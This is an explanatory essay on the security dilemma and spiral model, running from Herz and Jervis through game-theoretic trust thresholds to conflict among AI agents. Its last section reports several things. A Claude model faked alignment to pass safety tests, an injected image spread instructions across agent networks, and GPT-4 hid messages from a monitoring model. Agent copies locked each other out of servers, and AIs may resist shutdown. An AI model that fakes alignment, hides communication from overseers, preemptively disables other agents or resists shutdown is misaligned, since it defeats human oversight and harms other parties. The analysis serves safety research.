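# The security dilemma among AI agents that cannot verify each other's values

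## What are the security dilemma and the spiral model?

The security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one party takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others. Parties who all want peace can then still arm against each other, and sometimes fight. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem among states since 1950. It may also arise among AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals and act with little human supervision. These agents increasingly deal with others whose values they cannot check, and an agent that guards itself against another may seem threatening and lead the other to do the same.

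John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others, even if none of them is greedy. This makes the others less secure, and they "prepare for the worst" in turn. Herz thought this vicious circle was as old as human society, and he regarded the nuclear standoff of his day as merely its extreme form.

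The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea. In his 1950 essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he wrote that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while later historians often find two parties who were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) explains that the predicament worked through fear, which hides peaceable intentions until even states anxious to avoid war come to think it inevitable. Butterfield repeated the argument in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, where, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he saw no prospect that leaders could overcome their mutual suspicion. Unlike Herz, he attributed the predicament to universal human sin and not to the lack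 of a common government. He also thought it lay behind all war, a claim that Herz did not make and that is hard to reconcile with the war against Nazi Germany.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its modern form. His 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* described how fearful states misread one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why the dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others. He noted that a householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming law-abiding people, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. It therefore threatened any state with a coast, trade or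 colonies, whatever Britain intended.

### How a spiral runs

In Jervis's spiral model, two states that are both content with what they have can still come into conflict because they fear each other and misread each other's defensive moves.

1. A builds warships to protect its trade.
2. B can see the ships but not the motive. Ships that guard A's trade can also stop B's, so B takes them as a possible threat.
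3. B builds warships too, purely as a precaution.
4. A knows that it meant no harm and supposes that B knows this as well. On that assumption an innocent B had no reason to arm, so A concludes that B is planning an attack. A builds more ships, and B now has better grounds for fear than it had at the start.

The fourth step is the most harmful. Jervis traced it to two linked failures of empathy: leaders do not see that their own arms may alarm others, so they do not see that others may arm out of fear. He illustrated it with a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and he recommended reminding any nation that complained of the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, any nation's objection to the treaty was evidence that it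 planned aggression.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on the 1976 book, gives three explanations for why leaders reason this way. The first is psychological: people think too well of their own conduct. When they act aggressively, they believe that circumstances forced them to, and they assume that the other side understands this. They therefore mistake hostility they provoked for unprovoked malice, and expect the other side to back down once somebody calls its bluff. Second, patriotic schoolbooks make matters worse by leaving a population unaware of the injuries its country has done to others. Third, some leaders believe that states generally give in to threats, although threatened states more often push back.

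A leader who does not recognize the security dilemma will wrongly assume that money is the only drawback of building arms, so building more will seem safer whenever there is doubt. Jervis thought it very likely that two contented states with such leaders would end up at war, or at least in more conflict than their circumstances required.

Spirals can also happen without a mistake. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals caused by blunders from spirals caused by the security dilemma itself. In the second kind, a state knows that its measures threaten others and will provoke them, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. His example of a blunder is the American advance towards China's border on the Yalu river in 1950, when the United States did not grasp that China saw a vital interest in keeping its forces away. Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral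 model" for the blunders, whereas Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera's distinction still matters in practice, because better understanding can correct a blunder but won't free a state from the dilemma if it cannot protect itself without endangering its neighbour.

### The deterrence model

The 1976 book also describes a rival to the spiral model, the deterrence model, in which conflict comes from a truly aggressive party that nobody firmly opposed. Its target makes a concession, hoping to satisfy it. The aggressor takes the concession as weakness and makes a larger demand, backed by a threat. Eventually the target decides to resist and says so, but the aggressor no longer believes its warnings, goes too far, and sets off a war.

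The spiral and deterrence models both centre on misperception, and in both a government chooses a policy that it expects to improve the other side's behaviour but that makes it worse. However, they give opposite advice. If the other side is frightened, threats confirm its fears and conciliation calms it. If it is an aggressor, conciliation emboldens it and threats restrain it. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the years before 1914 as an example of the spiral: Germany built up its navy to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests, and Britain responded with more ships and closer ties to France. The usual example for the deterrence model is Hitler. Jervis himself warned that people who take the security dilemma seriously are more likely to mistake an aggressor for an insecure state. British leaders, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First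 World War, supposed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

So a government has to work out which kind of counterpart it faces. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout offers some tests. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state assumes that its target knows too and takes any concession as a sign of fear. Appeasement may be safer with an aggressor that does not see itself as one. Conceding to a claim that both sides consider legitimate signals less weakness than conceding to one that both know is baseless. Concessions to a strong state are riskier than concessions to a weak one, since the strong state will think its threats produced them. Concessions that add to the other side's power are also riskier, because they may let it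 take more than it could before.

These tests require knowledge of the other side's aims, which the parties lack. A frightened state and an aggressive state may buy the same tanks. Critics of the spiral model doubt that purely defensive aims are as common among states as the model implies.

### Offence advantage and distinguishability

Jervis argued in 1978 that two features of the situation decide how hard the dilemma bites, even if nobody's intentions change.

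One is offence advantage, a condition in which striking first is easier or more rewarding than defending. It works through cost and timing. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response can be smaller still, and the race eventually stops. When attack is cheaper, each response has to be larger than the last. If whoever moves first gains a large edge, a state that merely expects war has a reason to start it and cannot safely wait for clear evidence. Jervis compared this to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon.

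The other feature is distinguishability, or how well observers can tell defensive moves from offensive ones. Fortifications and fixed guns cannot occupy territory, so a state that relies on them and a small army gives its neighbours little to fear. Heavy mobile artillery is most useful for breaking through fortifications, so buying it suggests that a state may be planning to attack. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning when a neighbour starts to prepare an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need.

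Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether anyone could distinguish offensive from defensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, quipped that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Context does blur the distinction. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles must wait for the enemy to come. Aggressors also build defences, as Hitler did with his line of forts. Jervis's answer, which seems right, was that many cases are clear even if some cannot be settled, and that observers can often judge whether a weapon is *more* useful for attack than for defence.

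Combining the two features gives four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive moves from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises tip into war | A security dilemma exists, but all sides may still be able to feel safe at once |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

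Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right cell, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies that can defend can usually also advance. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Governments wrongly believed that the next war would be short and that the side that mobilised first would win, so each hurried to mobilise once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if governments had understood the technology they already owned, they would have been in the bottom right cell, with every army rushing to its own trenches. So what the parties believe about offence and defence can matter as much as the facts.

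Jervis found a clearer example of offensive and defensive weapons that can be told apart in nuclear forces. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so each side's build-up endangers the other's ability to retaliate. Submarine-launched missiles are poorly suited to destroying submarines, so two states that rely on them can each add as many as they like without weakening the other's deterrent.

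### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides an exact way to describe the problem. Two parties each decide whether to show restraint or attack. There are four possible outcomes: both show restraint, both attack, only the first attacks, or only the second attacks. The analysis depends on how each party ranks these outcomes. The table shows your ranking as one of the players, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). It uses Jervis's letters, C for cooperating and D for defecting, with your move first.

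| Outcome | Assurance game (stag hunt) | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint (CC) | 1 | 2 |
| You attack, the other holds back (DC) | 2 | 1 |
| Both attack (DD) | 3 | 3 |
| You hold back, the other attacks (CD) | 4 | 4 |

Only the top two rows differ, but the games play out differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is better for you whatever the other side does. If it holds back, you get your first choice instead of your second, and if it attacks, you get your third instead of your fourth. Two rational players who play only once will therefore attack each other, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Trust does not help, because a player certain of the other's restraint would still attack.

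In the assurance game, a player who is certain that the other will show restraint will show restraint too. The game's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can desert to chase a rabbit. They all prefer stag, but a hunter who expects someone to desert should go after the rabbit now, since staying at his post would leave him with nothing. Jervis listed reasons to expect desertion that involve no ill will. Another hunter might misunderstand the situation, fail to control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or doubt a third hunter. Voicing suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to suspect the hunter who voices it.

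The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma involve different kinds of player. A benign agent prefers mutual restraint to what it could gain by attacking a restrained counterpart, as in the assurance game. A hostile agent would attack even if it were sure its counterpart would show restraint, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the spiral model, two benign parties each fear that the other is hostile. In the deterrence model, a benign party mistakes a hostile one for benign.

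Jervis noted that when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated indefinitely, each side would gladly give up its power to defect if the other did too, and the game can be analysed much like a stag hunt. If mutual attack becomes so damaging that it is the worst outcome for both players, the game becomes Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to attack does best to yield. Each player therefore has a reason to appear unwilling to yield, which is the logic behind deterrent threats.

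Jervis held that the fear of being attacked while holding back drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve tonight without food may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly and wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolution abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which threatened them. A party that can survive being cheated can let the other side move first and then respond, but one that cannot must act on its estimate of how likely the other is to hold back. Formal models of the dilemma are used to calculate how high that estimate must be for restraint to be worthwhile.

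## How can agents that want only to be safe end up fighting?

An agent that prefers peace still has to decide whether to count on it, and in the assurance game that decision comes down to one number. Four letters stand for what each outcome is worth to a benign agent:

- R: both sides show restraint.
- T: the agent attacks a counterpart that holds back.
- P: both sides attack.
- S: the agent holds back and the counterpart attacks.

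As in any assurance game, R is greater than T and P is greater than S. Let p be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that the counterpart will show restraint. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and attacking is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

Collecting terms gives p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

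The right-hand side is the trust threshold. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. An agent with these payoffs prefers peace to any other outcome, but it will attack a counterpart that it thinks is 60% likely to hold back, because attacking has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back has one of 2.4.

The threshold depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. R − T is the loss from attacking a counterpart that would have kept the peace, and P − S is the loss from holding back against one that attacks. If a worse defeat lowers S from 0 to −6, the threshold rises to 89%. If a surprise attack is instead nearly as good as peace, with T at 3.9, the threshold rises to 95%. An offence advantage both lowers S and raises T. Once T exceeds R, the agent is hostile and the threshold no longer applies. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the players being states,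 and the Effective Altruism Foundation has used the same family of games in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems.

Here p is the chance that the counterpart will hold back. This is lower than the chance that the counterpart is benign, because a benign counterpart may attack out of fear. Suppose the agent above is 80% sure that its counterpart is benign. If every benign counterpart held back, 80% would be enough for the agent to hold back too. But if the agent thinks a benign counterpart has a one in four chance of attacking out of fear, p is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and the agent attacks a counterpart that it believes is probably benign.

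### Reciprocal fear

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gave this problem its classic form. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. The chain ends, in Schelling's words, with "so he will; so we must." He worried that a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause a war by itself, could grow as each side took account of the other's fear.

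Schelling, an American economist, had first asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two fully rational players could fall into this trap. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5, which gives a trust threshold of one half. He then gave each player a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war. He concluded that if both players know these basic risks, fear doesn't build up by degrees.

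If each player has a 20% chance of attacking by accident, both still choose restraint. The risk of accidents makes peace worth less to them, but it gives neither a reason to attack deliberately. If one player's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the erratic player, foreseeing this, attacks deliberately too. The likelihood of attack either stays at the chance of an accident or jumps to certainty, and the endless "he thinks that I think" has no effect in either case.

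He found that the spiral returns when fear changes the probability that a player attacks, rather than producing a decision to attack. For example, two nervous people with guns may each fire by mistake, and each is more likely to do so when they see that the other is nervous. The same can happen without panic when governments rely on warning systems. A warning system can mistake birds for an attack or an attack for birds, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it retaliates. That makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to demand less evidence too.

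Schelling also noticed that the power to strike by surprise can hurt the party that has it. With the payoffs above, a player facing a 60% risk of attack will strike first, and its counterpart, knowing this, strikes too. If the first player can no longer strike by surprise, its threshold for holding back drops to one third, so it holds back, and both are better off. He compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

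### How a few hostile agents spoil peace for many

Schelling's players could see each other's risks. Suppose instead that agents differ in how much trust they need, and that no agent can see another's threshold. In a large population, some agents are hostile and always attack. The rest are benign, with thresholds spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. Every agent knows these proportions, and each meets a stranger.

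If 10% of agents are hostile, 90% of strangers will hold back as long as every benign agent does. No benign agent needs more than 80% of strangers to hold back in order to do so itself, so all the benign agents hold back.

If 25% of agents are hostile, at most 75% can be expected to show restraint. That is too low for benign agents with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.8, so they attack. They are an eighth of the benign agents, and once they attack, the expected share showing restraint falls to about 66%. Agents with thresholds between 0.66 and 0.75 then attack too, which lowers the share to 48%. It then falls to 15% and finally to zero, so every benign agent ends up attacking, even though three quarters of the population is benign.

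The table follows the reasoning for three populations. The figures give the expected share of all agents that show restraint.

| Step | 10% hostile | 21% hostile | 25% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every benign agent restrains itself | 90% | 79% | 75% |
| After one round of reasoning | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| Two rounds | 90% | 73% | 48% |
| Three rounds | 90% | 65% | 15% |
| Four rounds | 90% | 50% | 0% |
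| Five rounds | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Six rounds | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Complete restraint among benign agents can last when up to 20% of agents are hostile. At 21%, restraint falls by only two percentage points in the first round, so a casual observer might think the peace was holding, but no restraint remains after the sixth round.

Even the safe population is safe only if its members expect it to be. Suppose a rumour leads everyone in the 10% population to expect 70% restraint instead of 90%. Then only 67.5% would restrain themselves. As expectations fell to match, restraint would drop to 62%, then 49%, 21% and none. The rumour would have come true although nobody's values had changed. Agents that never reasoned about one another, but adjusted each month to how often others had attacked the month before, would move through the same figures.

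Baliga and Sjöström proved a much stronger version of this result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two players each decide whether to build new weapons. Each player knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. The two costs are drawn independently from a distribution that both players know. A player that builds alone gains a small amount µ, and a player that stays unarmed while the other builds loses a larger amount d. If neither builds, both get zero. Players with c below µ are hostile, since they are better off building whatever the other does. In the terms used above, a player's trust threshold is (d − c) / (d − µ), so a player with a lower c needs more trust before it will refrain.

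Their "multiplier condition" is that F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. When it holds, the game has only one equilibrium (a pattern of play in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's), and in it everybody builds. This is true however small µ is, and so however rare the hostile players are.

A few hostile players can lead everyone to arm. Suppose the cost of building arms is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across players, being the only one to build gains 1, and facing an armed rival unarmed costs 125. Only 1% of players are hostile, meaning they would build even if they were sure their rival would not. A 1% risk of facing one is enough to make players who are almost hostile build too, which raises the share building to 2.2%. The higher risk leads a few more to build, and the share rises to 3.8%, 5.7% and 8%. It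 passes half in the eleventh round of this reasoning and reaches everyone in the fourteenth.

The average benign agent has a trust threshold of 0.6 here, as in the earlier population. But thresholds here run from 0.2 to 1, so at every level of risk some agent is just nervous enough to be the next to arm. In the earlier population, no benign agent needed more than 80% confidence, so 20% hostile agents were not enough on their own to make any benign agent arm, and peace could survive. Peace therefore depends more on the most nervous benign agents than on the typical one.

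Under the theorem, some doubt need not destroy peace. If players with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails, the contagion stops partway and some players refrain. The condition also fails when each side can estimate the other's costs within a narrow band. The unravelling also assumes that both players know the distribution of costs and follow the logic through every round, and Schelling doubted that people have the stamina for long chains of "he thinks". In the 1% example, if players stopped reasoning after three rounds, 94% of the population would remain unarmed.

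Distrust also has to run both ways for a tiny risk to grow like this. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, contagion cannot start if one player's preferences are common knowledge, because the other player then has no doubts about them that could grow into fear. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that when the risk is large, both sides can fight even if one is known to be benign. If that side distrusts the other beyond its threshold, it attacks, and the other attacks because it expects this. An agent that has proved its own good character may therefore still end up fighting if it distrusts the other agent enough.

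Fear does not always spread from one side to the other. Using a later bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to give way, as in the game of Chicken.

The 2004 paper also offers a surprising way out that uses only talk. Every player wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every player has a reason to sound peaceful, and a simple scheme in which tough players say "hawk" and gentle ones say "dove" fails. In the scheme that works, gentle players say "dove", and so do the toughest, who want their rivals unarmed. Players in the middle say "hawk", because they most want to know what the other side will do. Two players who say "hawk" recognise each other as middling,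 and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the gentle ones don't build. They can risk this because the players who say "dove" no longer include the middling ones, through whom fear had spread from the hostile few to the gentle many.

If hostile players are rare enough, talk of this kind cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But a hostile player will sometimes arm against a trusting one, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk cannot prevent the race without this risk. They cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35% of Britain's, a promise Hitler had no intention of keeping.

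### Which spirals need a mistake?

Jervis thought that spirals depended in part on irrationality, because "the actors do not understand" the theory or follow its advice. This must be right if both sides are benign and both know it, since they could agree to hold back. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled an arms race between states that don't know each other's motives. Each state is either greedy or interested only in security, and all of them reason correctly. He showed that an arms build-up can make a rational observer more afraid.

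Kydd's model produces this result only because each state is unsure both what its rival wants and how afraid its rival is. Private intelligence reports leave some security seekers trusting and others fearful, so only some of them build up arms. If none did, a build-up would prove that a state was greedy, and if all did, it would reveal nothing about the state's motives.

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of states are hostile and build, 20% are benign but fearful and also build, and 60% are benign and trusting and do not. A state that sees its rival build should raise its suspicion from 20% to 50%, because half of all builders are hostile. With the payoffs from the start of this section, a benign state will hold back only if it is at least two thirds confident that its rival will too, and its confidence is now at most 50%. Two benign but fearful states can each make this inference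 about the other without error and go to war.

If the observer makes the mistake that Jervis described and assumes the rival knows it has nothing to fear, it leaves the fearful 20% out of the calculation. All the remaining builders are hostile, so its suspicion jumps to 100%. A spiral can therefore begin without bias, but the certainty of Dean Acheson's reply to the senators requires it. Kydd also saw no good reason for two states to draw different conclusions from the same public evidence. If they do, either the cause is psychological or one of them has private information.

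Jervis's account also needs bias to explain suspicion that grows in every case, because correct reasoning cannot produce it. In the example, a state that sees its rival refrain from building should drop its suspicion from 20% to zero. Averaged over the 40% of rivals that build and the 60% that do not, suspicion is still 20%. Kydd's model therefore also includes downward spirals, in which trusting states reveal that they are trusting by not building. He found that weak states and those for which a race or a war would be costly are especially likely to do this. If real governments become more suspicious whatever their rivals do, they are not reasoning as the states in Kydd's model do.

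In Kydd's model, war between two security seekers also requires a first-strike advantage. Without one, frightened states may waste money on weapons, but neither gains by using them first.

### How common are tragic spirals?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007, first published 2005) argued that trustworthy states can end up in conflict, but that an observer who sees a conflict should become more inclined to think someone involved is untrustworthy. This goes against the way people often use the spiral model. He expected tragic spirals, in which both sides are security seekers, to be a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves.

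Suppose each state has a 10% chance of being hostile, any pair that includes a hostile state fights, and pairs of benign states fight by mistake 5% of the time. Pairs with a hostile member make up 19% of all pairs. The other 81% are benign pairs, and those that fight by mistake make up about 4% of all pairs. So about four of every 23 conflicts are tragic, meaning that both states are benign. That share depends heavily on the 5% error rate, though. In a population like Baliga and Sjöström's, where fear spreads through the whole population, benign pairs always arm and most arms races are tragic.

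Acemoglu and Wolitzky, two economists at MIT, dispute the claim on other grounds. Kydd's result comes from a game that the parties play once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky first study a case where one agent moves and the other sees the move, perhaps wrongly, before replying. They then study what happens when the agents repeat this exchange many times.

Taking turns helps, as long as agents see each other's moves clearly. If the earlier agent with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 moves first and a benign counterpart will answer in kind, it can no longer win by surprise, so attacking is always worth 2. Restraint is worth 4 if the counterpart is benign and 0 if not, so the agent needs to be only 50% confident that the counterpart is benign, compared with two thirds when both move simultaneously. If the counterpart misreads restraint as attack 10% of the time, the requirement rises to 56%. At 25% it is back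 to two thirds, and at higher error rates taking turns is worse than moving simultaneously.

The second agent has a harder problem. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the first agent is hostile, and knows that it misreads restraint as an attack one time in ten. If it then sees what looks like an attack, it should raise its estimate to 53%. A benign agent with these payoffs fights back, and in 47% of such cases the first agent had held back.

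Whether two benign agents recover from a misread move depends on who learns of the misreading. If both can see how each move came across, the agent that made the move knows that the other misread it, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the two will eventually recognise each other as benign and settle into peace. If only the receiver knows what it saw, the agent that made the move later faces an attack and cannot tell whether the attacker is hostile or is a benign agent responding to a misread move. Each then has reason to think worse of the other, and the conflict can become permanent. In this setting, conflict between benign agents can remain fairly likely even as the chance of a misreading shrinks towards zero, so more accurate perception alone won't solve the problem. The model assumes that agents care only about the current round, which removes any reason to hold back once or twice to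 test the other side, so patient agents might escape some of these conflicts.

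## What changes when the parties are AI agents instead of states?

AI agents' trust thresholds, and how often they have to choose between restraint and attack, depend on facts about software that have no close match among states. Herz traced the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above the parties. Two agents that work for one company have such an authority, since an administrator can overrule both. Agents from rival companies that meet on a shared platform may have only the platform's operator above them, and the operator may not be watching.

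### What one agent cannot know about another

Jervis's states mainly doubt each other's motives. An AI agent has at least four separate things to doubt in another.

Developers shape an AI agent's values largely by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer, and they cannot reliably check the result. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect this method to work less well as AI systems become more capable. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude, which decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its safety tests. So a developer may vouch for its agent honestly and still be wrong.

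The agent's instructions are another unknown. One model can work for thousands of users at once, and an agent with benign values may have instructions that conflict with another agent's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction.

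An agent may also do harm through incompetence. If it deletes a rival's files while tidying a server, the result looks much like sabotage to the rival.

Finally, an attacker may have taken the agent over. The closest equivalent among states is a coup, which neighbours usually notice. Agents built on language models receive both their orders and their data as text or images, so a web page or an email can contain commands that an agent then obeys. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a study in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other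 companies, argues that engineers should treat the model inside any agent as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it.

These doubts compound. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its counterpart has benign values, and equally sure that the counterpart's instructions are harmless, that it is competent, and that no attacker controls it. If the four risks are independent, the chance that nothing is wrong is about 81%. An agent with a trust threshold of 85% would then attack, even though it is 95% sure on each point. The doubts also need different remedies. Asking the counterpart's owner can clear up a clash of instructions but won't reveal hidden values, and proof of good training doesn't help much if an attacker now controls the agent.

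### What makes the dilemma worse

Shared computer systems often favour offence over defence. An agent with administrator rights can cancel another's account, change its keys or kill its processes with a single command, after which the victim cannot retaliate in kind. In many runs of Anthropic's test, one agent ended the conflict this way.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* helps explain why this matters. It describes a nuclear standoff, which the paper compares with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's means of retaliation, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. A first strike breaks even when the prize, V, satisfies

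πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the rival is worthwhile only for a prize above 910. The threshold falls to 102 at a 50% chance, about 12 at 90%, and 1 if the strike is certain to work. The paper argues that the AGI race has no credible threat of retaliation, because the winner would dominate completely. Locking a rival out of a shared server can be nearly as certain on a small scale, so an agent may have reason to try it for a modest gain unless somebody outside the server can punish it.

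Speed makes this worse. A naval race took years, and governments could negotiate between one shipbuilding programme and the next. Agents can go through the same cycle of precaution and counter-precaution before any person has read the first alert. Hammond and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that automated trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Having a person in charge does not always help. In Iraq in 2003, a US missile defence system running automatically shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, and they trusted it.

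Agents also find it hard to build reputations. Jervis noted that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can work much like a stag hunt, but this requires players to recognise each other and remember what happened. Many agents begin each task with no record of earlier ones, and an owner can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start another in minutes. Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to earn little trust by default. Anthropic similarly writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Unique identifiers for agents would help if owners could not discard them at will.

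Even a good record goes out of date when the developer updates the model or the owner rewrites its instructions, because the agent may then behave differently. States face a slower version of this problem. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power, which Russia could not credibly promise not to use. A state's power usually takes years to grow, but an agent's can increase sharply with a single update, so a benign agent may fear what its counterpart will soon become even if it trusts it now.

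### What eases it

Agents also have some advantages over governments. They can exchange messages with almost no effort and in far more detail than diplomats do. This should prevent many conflicts that arise from ignorance, such as when two agents don't know that they have contradictory orders. It helps less where interests diverge, because each side then has a reason to hide or distort what it knows. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems, if sufficiently robust, could also avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse, since they can weigh a lot of information quickly and state how uncertain they are. That would reduce spirals caused by blunders, but not those in which each side reasons correctly from what it knows.

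Unlike a state, an AI agent can be copied and tested. A party that has a copy of another's agent can try it on many inputs before dealing with it, and in principle one agent can read another's code. Hammond and colleagues report that theorists have proved such openness can reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but that it has found no practical use so far. Rival companies have commercial reasons not to hand over their models. The tested copy may also differ from the agent the party later deals with, and the misaligned Claude shows that a model may behave well because it expects a test.

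Logs may be more useful in the near term. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two benign agents eventually recover from a misread move if both can see how it came across. A shared log that neither can alter would partly meet that condition by showing the agent that made the move what the other recorded. But a log may not reveal everything the agents communicate. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, the language model GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time while an equally capable model watched.

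Agents need not fear destruction the way people and governments do. An owner can restore a deleted agent from a copy, and an agent that loses access to a server may regain it the next day. Such an agent can wait and see, as Britain could after the Napoleonic Wars. But this depends on the agent's goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI pursuing a long-term goal has strong reasons to resist shutdown or reprogramming, because either would stop it from achieving that goal.

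The biggest difference from states may be that agents have human principals, the people or companies they act for, who can settle a dispute or reverse a lockout. The table shows how a benign agent's trust threshold changes with what happens after a lockout. The payoffs are invented, with mutual restraint worth 4 and mutual attack worth 2.

| After one agent locks the other out | Payoff to the attacker | Payoff to the victim | Trust threshold |
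|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker keeps almost all the benefits of peace | 3.9 | 0 | 95% |
| The attacker gains less, and the victim stays locked out | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| An administrator soon restores the victim's access | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| An administrator restores access and penalises the attacker | 2 | 1.5 | 20% |

An administrator who is too slow to prevent an attack can therefore still do a lot to keep the peace, provided the agents know in advance that the administrator will reliably act afterward. Some agents in Anthropic's test asked for a human. This remedy is weaker when agents have different principals, because each agent may ask its own, and the principals may distrust one another or want opposite things.

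### Copies of one model

If two agents are copies of the same model, each has unusually good evidence of how the other will respond, because it can consider what it would do itself. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument, which some decision theorists accept, that an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy because the near-copy will probably make the same choice. Salib and Goldstein go further and treat copies as a single decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate.

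But copies of a model share goals only if their instructions agree. In Anthropic's test, three copies of one model fought over a program because their instructions conflicted, despite their similar values.

Similarity also changes how fear spreads, making peace sturdier but its collapse more sudden. A population with 21% hostile agents was enough to end the peace when benign agents' trust thresholds ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. If the benign agents are all copies with a threshold of 0.6, they all hold back as long as they expect at least 60% of strangers to do the same, so peace can survive with up to 40% hostile agents. At 41% they all attack at once, with no gradual decline to warn anyone.

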